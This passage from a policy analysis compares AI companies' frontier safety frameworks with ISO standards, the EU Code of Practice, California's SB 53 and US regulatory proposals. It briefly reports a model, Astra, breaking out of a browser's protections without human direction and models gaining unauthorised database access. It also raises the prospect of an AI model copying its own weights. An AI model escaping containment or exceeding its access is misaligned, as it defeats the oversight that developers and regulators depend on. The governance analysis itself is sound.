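The process follows the same order as an ISO/IEC 27001 risk assessment. But Meta fixes the worst outcomes in advance, so it can't lower the harm score of a biological attack the way the payroll company lowered the score for misdirected wages. Meta also assesses how much the model would contribute to an attack, whereas ISO/IEC 27001 requires an assessment of realistic likelihood. This change is sensible because the risk is so hard to estimate, but it makes the assessment depend heavily on the meaning of "substantially".

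Meta publishes far more about its reasoning than ISO/IEC 27001 requires. However, its Chief AI Officer both oversees the whole evaluation process and approves releases, without needing an outside body's agreement. In this respect, Meta's framework leaves the organisation as much discretion as the ISO standard does.

Under the first version of Meta's framework, a model reached the threshold if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. A model that gave an attacker excellent help could stay below that threshold if a rival's model gave the same help. Under version 2, a model reaches the threshold if it would "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, which is much stricter and covers this case.

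Meta also changed its commitment on models whose critical risk it can't reduce. In the first version, it promised to "stop development" and apply a table of measures, but the equivalent sentence in version 2 includes only the table. The overview of version 2 still makes tested safeguards a condition for developing or releasing a model that would substantially contribute to a scenario, but the old sentence was plainer and easier to hold Meta to.

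### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave reasons and suggested improvements for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

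They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best performer on every criterion.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

These percentages depend heavily on the benchmark's criteria. The benchmark requires paired triggers, meaning that if a measure of danger reaches a set level, a measure of protection must reach another. For instance, a developer might promise that once a model passes a certain virology test, fewer than one in 1,000 expert attempts to get past its safeguards will succeed. Companies also score higher for specifying safeguards in advance, so one that deliberately leaves them open, as Anthropic now does for future dangers, will lose marks even if its reasons are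 good. Siméon Campos co-wrote the study and was lead author of the benchmark, so the scores partly measure agreement with one group's view of good practice.

Some of the low scores are harder to excuse. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will accept, and most relied on words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. Even ISO/IEC 27001 requires an organisation to set risk criteria. The companies may have private criteria, but outsiders can't use those to judge a decision. Most also scored near zero on looking for dangers outside the familiar categories, although an objectives-based approach is supposed to be good at this.

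Governance has the widest gap between the median and the ceiling, at 55 percentage points. Companies also have the least reason to wait for better science in this area, because banks and airlines already have internal auditors and risk officers. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, without making clear who would make the final decision.

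The study assesses what companies have written, not what they do. It looks more at whether a commitment is present than at how good it is, and another team might score the same text differently. A gap of a few points between two companies therefore means little.

### What the companies have changed since

METR counted common elements without scoring them. All twelve policies included safeguards for released models, and eleven included security for model weights. Nine set conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. Only seven committed to drawing out a model's full abilities during tests.

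METR's count used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, version 2 of OpenAI's, version 3.0 of Google's and the first version of Meta's. All but OpenAI's have since changed. Anthropic withdrew its unconditional promise to pause in February 2026, so the figure of eight for halting development may now overstate what companies would do.

The scores from December 2025 are out of date for the same reason. Meta now names the two executives who rate a model's risk and decide on its release, which would probably raise its governance score. Google added a one-paragraph section on governance in version 3.1, but it names nobody. The GovAI post points out that readers still can't tell who may block a release, or what happens when internal teams disagree. Google published the new version without a press release, but mentions the change in a note added to its September 2025 post about the previous version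 (Google DeepMind, 2025).

METR's side-by-side quotations also show a difference in baselines that a count can't capture. OpenAI compares a model's help with known weapons with that of the tools available in 2021, while Google uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. Both baselines are fixed. If a company instead compared its model with the best rival on the market, each new release would make the next one look less dangerous, even as all of them became more capable. Google avoids this problem when it defines its thresholds but partly reintroduces it later, because it may count weakly protected rival models as a reason to accept the remaining risk.

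### Where companies name their tests

Companies mostly name the specific tests they use in reports on individual models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) collects these tests. Its list for Anthropic includes a virology test that uses images as well as text, a test of whether a model can get dangerous DNA orders past a supplier's screening, and part of LAB-Bench, a set of questions on biological skills. For the more dangerous ASL-4 level, Anthropic used tests of creative biology and short tasks in computational biology. It also reported results that would rule a capability in or out.

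Anthropic is unusual in matching its tests to levels in this way. The institute, which grades AI companies on safety, found that companies seldom map the danger signs in their frameworks to specific tests. A reader may know that a framework covers biological weapons and that a model scored 60% on a virology test, but not whether 60% is a reason for concern.

A company that keeps its tests out of the framework can replace a saturated test without rewriting its policy. Before training each model, it could still publish the tests and the scores that would worry it. OpenAI sets such scores in advance, but it published Astra's biology thresholds in the system card, next to the model's results, so outsiders had no earlier record to compare them with.

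## Laws and proposed government standards

California can fine a large AI developer for breaking its own safety framework. The European Union requires the makers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce severe risks, and they can follow a Code of Practice to show that they do. In both places developers still decide how much risk is acceptable, as they do under ISO/IEC 42001. Several proposals from 2026 would give the US government more say in that decision.

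### What the EU Code prescribes

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models could cause. The European Commission considers the chapter relevant to only a small number of providers.

A company that signs the chapter must assess each of these models for four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It must also search for other risks, such as those to public health or democratic processes. This duty fills a gap, because Stelling and colleagues scored most companies near zero on looking for unfamiliar dangers.

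The company also needs a written framework that covers when it will run quick tests during development, how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, which safeguards each level of danger requires, and when it expects to reach the next level. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, receives an unredacted copy.

| Subject | What the Code fixes | What the company decides |
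|---|---|---|
| Framework | Its contents, a review at least every 12 months, and a changelog with reasons | The processes it describes |
| Risk tiers | They must be measurable, refer to capabilities and include one the model hasn't reached | Where each tier lies |
| Acceptance | No development, release or use unless the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin | How much risk is acceptable, and how wide the margin is |
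| Evaluation | The quality of the tests and the testers | Which tests to run and which results matter |
| Security | Some of the attackers to protect against, and a list of measures | Any further attackers, and equivalents for the listed measures |

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a company might define a tier and the safeguards it requires. In its example for cyberattacks, a model reaches the tier when it can solve half of the problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The company then needs security at RAND's level SL3 and must check the identity of customers who want the model's advanced cyber abilities. METR notes that the Code prescribes none of this. Another company could choose two hours or 80, and its tier would be just as measurable.

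An eight-hour tier would be little use for OpenAI's Astra, which broke out of a browser's protections without human direction. But a company must always have a tier that its model hasn't reached, so OpenAI would have to write a harder one. The Code can therefore stay the same while each company's numbers change, which avoids the problem PCI DSS had with seven-character passwords.

If a risk isn't acceptable, the company must add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, and assess it again before going ahead. Unlike the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI, the Code has no explicit exception for when rivals are careless, though a company could try to write one into its own definition of acceptable risk.

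CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that companies must set this definition in advance, so they can't adjust their tolerance to suit a release. This protection is limited because a company may update its framework at any time if it records the reason, much as Anthropic did shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4. Under the Code, the AI Office would see such a change within five business days of its approval and could ask about it.

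### Evaluation without named tests

The Code requires evaluations to be scientifically sound, realistic and reproducible, but it doesn't make any specific test compulsory. Testers must try at least as hard as the attackers they have in mind. Suitable testers have a doctorate, a published evaluation method or three years' relevant experience. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

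Before release, the company normally sends the AI Office all the relevant results, with at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation. If a model scored badly on a virology test because it kept refusing to answer, these random examples would probably reveal this even if a summary hid it.

Many of these duties refer to the "state of the art", which the Code defines as the forefront of research, beyond what companies already accept as best practice. When researchers find a better way to draw out a model's abilities, companies have to use a method at least as good, even if the Code hasn't been rewritten. A signatory that left out basic techniques, as Anthropic's testers did in 2024, would struggle to call its tests state of the art.

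However, someone has to determine where the forefront is, and many of the people who know work for the companies, so Decker's warning about regulators who rely on industry experts to define compliance applies. A company could argue that a difficult technique is still experimental, and an official without comparable experience would struggle to reply.

Outside evaluators provide a partial check. A company must use them unless the model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe, or it can't find anyone qualified after an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days. If the search fails, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This exception is realistic in a young profession, but a shortage of evaluators could leave the most unusual models with the least outside testing.

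### Replacing a listed security measure

The Code is most prescriptive about security. Each company sets a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include outside groups equivalent to about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million, which closely matches RAND's description of SL3. The goal must also cover insiders, including AI models, since a model might try to copy its own weights.

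An appendix pairs objectives with measures. One objective is to prevent unauthorised access to weights in storage or transit, and its measure is encryption of at least 256-bit strength, with the keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip built into a computer. A company may instead keep its keys in a separate tamper-resistant device at the data centre if the device achieves the same objective, but it must justify the substitution in its report to the AI Office.

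The arrangement is stricter than ISO/IEC 27001, which lets an organisation drop a control it considers unnecessary. It most resembles PCI DSS's customized approach. That approach requires a retailer's assessor to design and run tests of the replacement control, whereas the Code doesn't require anybody outside the company to test the key storage. It requires independent security reviews only where the company's own expertise is inadequate, and the company is presumably the first to judge that.

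The right to substitute applies only to these security measures. A company can't replace the four compulsory risks or the deadlines for reporting accidents, which range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property. The Code gives only examples of safeguards against misuse, such as filters and customer checks, so a company doesn't need permission to choose others.

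One exemption does depend on what other developers have released. A company need not apply the Code's security measures to a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download. This is sensible if the model is weaker in every respect, because a thief would gain little. But the exemption could do harm if the stolen model is weaker overall yet better at virology, and the Code doesn't specify how to compare two such models.

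### Enforcement in Europe

Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined in July 2025. The duties in the AI Act apply anyway, so a company that doesn't sign must show compliance another way. Signatories can still be challenged, because adhering to the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Harmonised European standards may eventually take over the Code's role.

Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission could begin enforcing these duties on 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. It is too early to know how hard the AI Office will press a company whose risk tiers seem too lenient. Under the Code, officials receive the company's reasoning and are entitled to more evidence, but they have no agreed level of risk to compare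 it with.

### California's SB 53

California relies even more on what companies write for themselves. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and some duties apply only to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The compute threshold is ten times the EU's and has the same weakness as a proxy for danger.

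The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk and how it applies safeguards. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only certain causes, such as expert-level help with weapons.

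This definition sets out which harms count, but not how likely a harm must be before a developer has to hold back its model. A developer could accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of such an incident if its framework allowed it.

The framework must also describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can cite its certificate here. But this provision requires only a description, so the Act doesn't make any particular standard compulsory. Certification also doesn't give a company the legal presumption of compliance that following a European harmonised standard would.

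The state's attorney general enforces the Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation* (2025). The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, and breaking the developer's own framework can count as a violation. Legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a separate analysis for the California State Assembly. The smallest "large" developer earns about $1.4 million a day, so the fine for one violation could be less than a day's revenue. Public embarrassment from a lawsuit may deter companies more than the fine.

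A law that penalizes companies for breaking their promises also gives them a reason to promise less. Under SB 53, a lapse like Anthropic's three-day delay in 2024 could count as a violation, while a company that had promised to test "as appropriate" would have no deadline. The Act limits this incentive somewhat by listing the subjects a framework must cover, but a company can cover them in vague terms.

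Companies can also change their promises, but they must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. As in Europe, the law would make a late change to a threshold visible but would not prevent it.

Legislators removed a requirement that developers publish risk assessments for models they use only internally. Developers instead send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. This gives officials some information about internal use, which product certificates usually don't cover, but outside researchers can't check the summaries.

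Changes that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated before signing New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 brought it close to California's SB 53. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish their safety protocols. Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. Repeat violations carry penalties of up to $3 million. The act also creates an oversight office within New York's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has no track record yet.

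### What officials can't yet verify

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the most useful evidence about it is still to come. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services is due to publish anonymised summaries of the incidents it has reviewed. Another department must recommend each year whether to update the Act's definitions.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends this gradual approach. Governments face an "evidence dilemma": if they act too early, they may entrench policies that don't work, and if they wait, serious harm may come first. SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management because they hold much of the expertise, and it lets officials check their claims. In the year after the law passed, models exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to databases, so companies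 now have real incidents to report as well as forecasts.

Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen its pool of evaluators, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The state has limited ability to check in all three areas. An official can confirm that a framework exists and covers the right subjects, but needs skilled testers with access to the model to find out whether it falls below a threshold. Automated research is even harder to check. METR couldn't determine whether progress had doubled, even with access to Anthropic's private figures.

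The careers of people who worked on the Carnegie report illustrate the competition for this expertise. One contributor now works at the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one adviser has joined OpenAI.

### A hazard scale written by the government

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned American proposal from November 2026, would replace much of this discretion. The standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months, with a plan for putting them into practice.

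The difference is clearest for a model that might help a beginner make a known virus.

| Approach | Who defines the dangerous level | Who chooses the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | The company, in measurable terms | The company, with listed security measures or equivalents |
| SB 53 | The company | The company |
| Hazard scale | Government agencies | Government agencies, for each level |

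A shared scale would make companies comparable, whereas Google and Anthropic now judge the acceleration of AI research against different thresholds. It would also be easier to enforce, because a court could ask whether a model at level 3 had the level 3 safeguards without first deciding what a reasonable developer would have done. Developers could also no longer choose the level of risk that everyone else has to bear.

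The proposal models its levels on nuclear hazard categories and laboratory biosafety levels. The comparison supports the idea that government can set safeguards for dangerous technology, but doing so is harder for AI. A nuclear facility's category depends largely on how much radioactive material it holds, which inspectors can measure. Nobody can measure a model's ability to help with a weapon as directly, and that ability can change when the model gets better tools.

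Six months is also very little time, given that environmental rules and ISO revisions have taken more than three years. If the agencies met the deadline, the tests behind the levels might become outdated as quickly as OpenAI's cyber tests did. The proposal sets a date for the first version but no schedule for revising it. The levels would probably last longer if they were described in words rather than tied to scores, with the tests in a separate list that officials could replace quickly.

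A more complicated objection is that regulators know less than developers, which is partly why Schuett and colleagues recommended starting with principles. For weapons, though, government laboratories hold classified knowledge that companies lack, and the proposal would involve those laboratories from the start. For loss of control, the main evidence comes from developers' own models and experiments. Officials might therefore be able to set fixed thresholds for AI help with nuclear or biological weapons well before they could set them for misaligned AI.

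The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made a related criticism of OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law. The blueprint called for severe-risk evaluations, comparable transparency reports and outside audits, but the institute found that these relied on evaluation methods and certified assessors "that do not yet exist". It expected building them to take several years. A hazard scale would face the same shortage, since a government can publish levels in six months and still have no reliable way to assign a model to one.

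### The White House accord

The Trump administration has chosen voluntary commitments. AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the president on 29 September 2026, according to a November note by the law firm Arnold & Porter. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

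The auditors could therefore be in place a month before they have a common standard. The content of the standards will matter more than this delay. Internal controls usually concern who approves a decision, who checks it and what records the company keeps. If the new standards follow that pattern, they will be closer to ISO/IEC 42001 than to a hazard scale, and a company could meet them while accepting a high level of risk. Auditors applying them could still catch lapses like Anthropic's missing classifiers on contractor traffic.

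In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups asked for binding standards set by "the government, not AI companies", arguing that voluntary agreements go only as far as the companies allow. Three weeks later, Senator Maria Cantwell proposed six principles for legislation, including mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, 2026).

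### Making flexible duties checkable

A law can limit a company's discretion without government-written levels by letting the developer choose its safeguards but giving someone independent the power to examine and reject that choice. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that constraints on frontier development can be verified and independently audited. The proposals differ mainly in what the auditor would be allowed to judge.

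Under *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026), a discussion draft from June, licensed outside organisations would audit whether a developer complies with the law and assess whether its framework, governance and safeguards are adequate for "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The assessment is more valuable than the audit, because an auditor who checked only compliance could pass a company that faithfully followed a weak framework, as an ISO certifier can. METR's review of Anthropic's February report was closer to an assessment of adequacy.

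Auditors still need a standard for judging whether a framework is adequate. Without one, two licensed auditors could reach opposite views of the same framework, and developers would prefer the more lenient auditor. If developers also choose and pay their auditors, those auditors would have the same conflict of interest as PCI DSS assessors. Licensing helps only if the government is willing to withdraw licences from auditors who approve poor work.

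The hazard-scale proposal would instead put a permanent team of federal examiners inside each leading company, with full access to its models and facilities. They would review safeguards during a model's development and could notice problems that an annual audit would miss. The proposal cites bank supervision as a precedent, but Northern Rock's supervisors also planned to monitor the bank closely, so closeness alone isn't enough. Examiners also need the skill to question a company's judgements and the authority to act on what they find. The proposal sets out legal penalties only for defence AI, so it is unclear what would happen to a developer of civilian models that ignored its examiners.

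According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), senators also debated a lighter duty, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Such a "duty of care" could cover dangers that nobody had listed, much as the FSA's broad principles covered Citigroup's bond trades. But a developer would learn what "reasonable" meant only when the government challenged it, and an official who doesn't know what to ask for may never challenge it.

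*Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI. They include the lack of defined acceptable risks, statutory powers to access models, independent verification and a power to stop a model. These gaps compound each other, because an inspector with no right of access sees only what the company offers and, with no power to stop a model, has to rely on persuasion after finding a danger.

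### What developers want from the law

Not all developers oppose regulation. Anthropic supported SB 53, while industry groups opposed it. In its blueprint, OpenAI accepts outside audits in principle, and the law Amodei proposed in November would apply to Anthropic as well as its rivals.

Anthropic has also proposed a federal bill. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, it would apply only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, and would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model. The figures resemble those in SB 53. A single federal authority would spare companies conflicting orders, but the outcome would depend on one department's expertise and willingness to act.

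The coalition behind the September letter wants states to keep the right to go further than federal law. Companies that operate nationally would benefit from a single set of rules, but a weak federal standard that overrode state laws would remove duties that already apply. California's law may be modest, but a developer there that wants to abandon its published framework must now either change the text publicly or risk a penalty.
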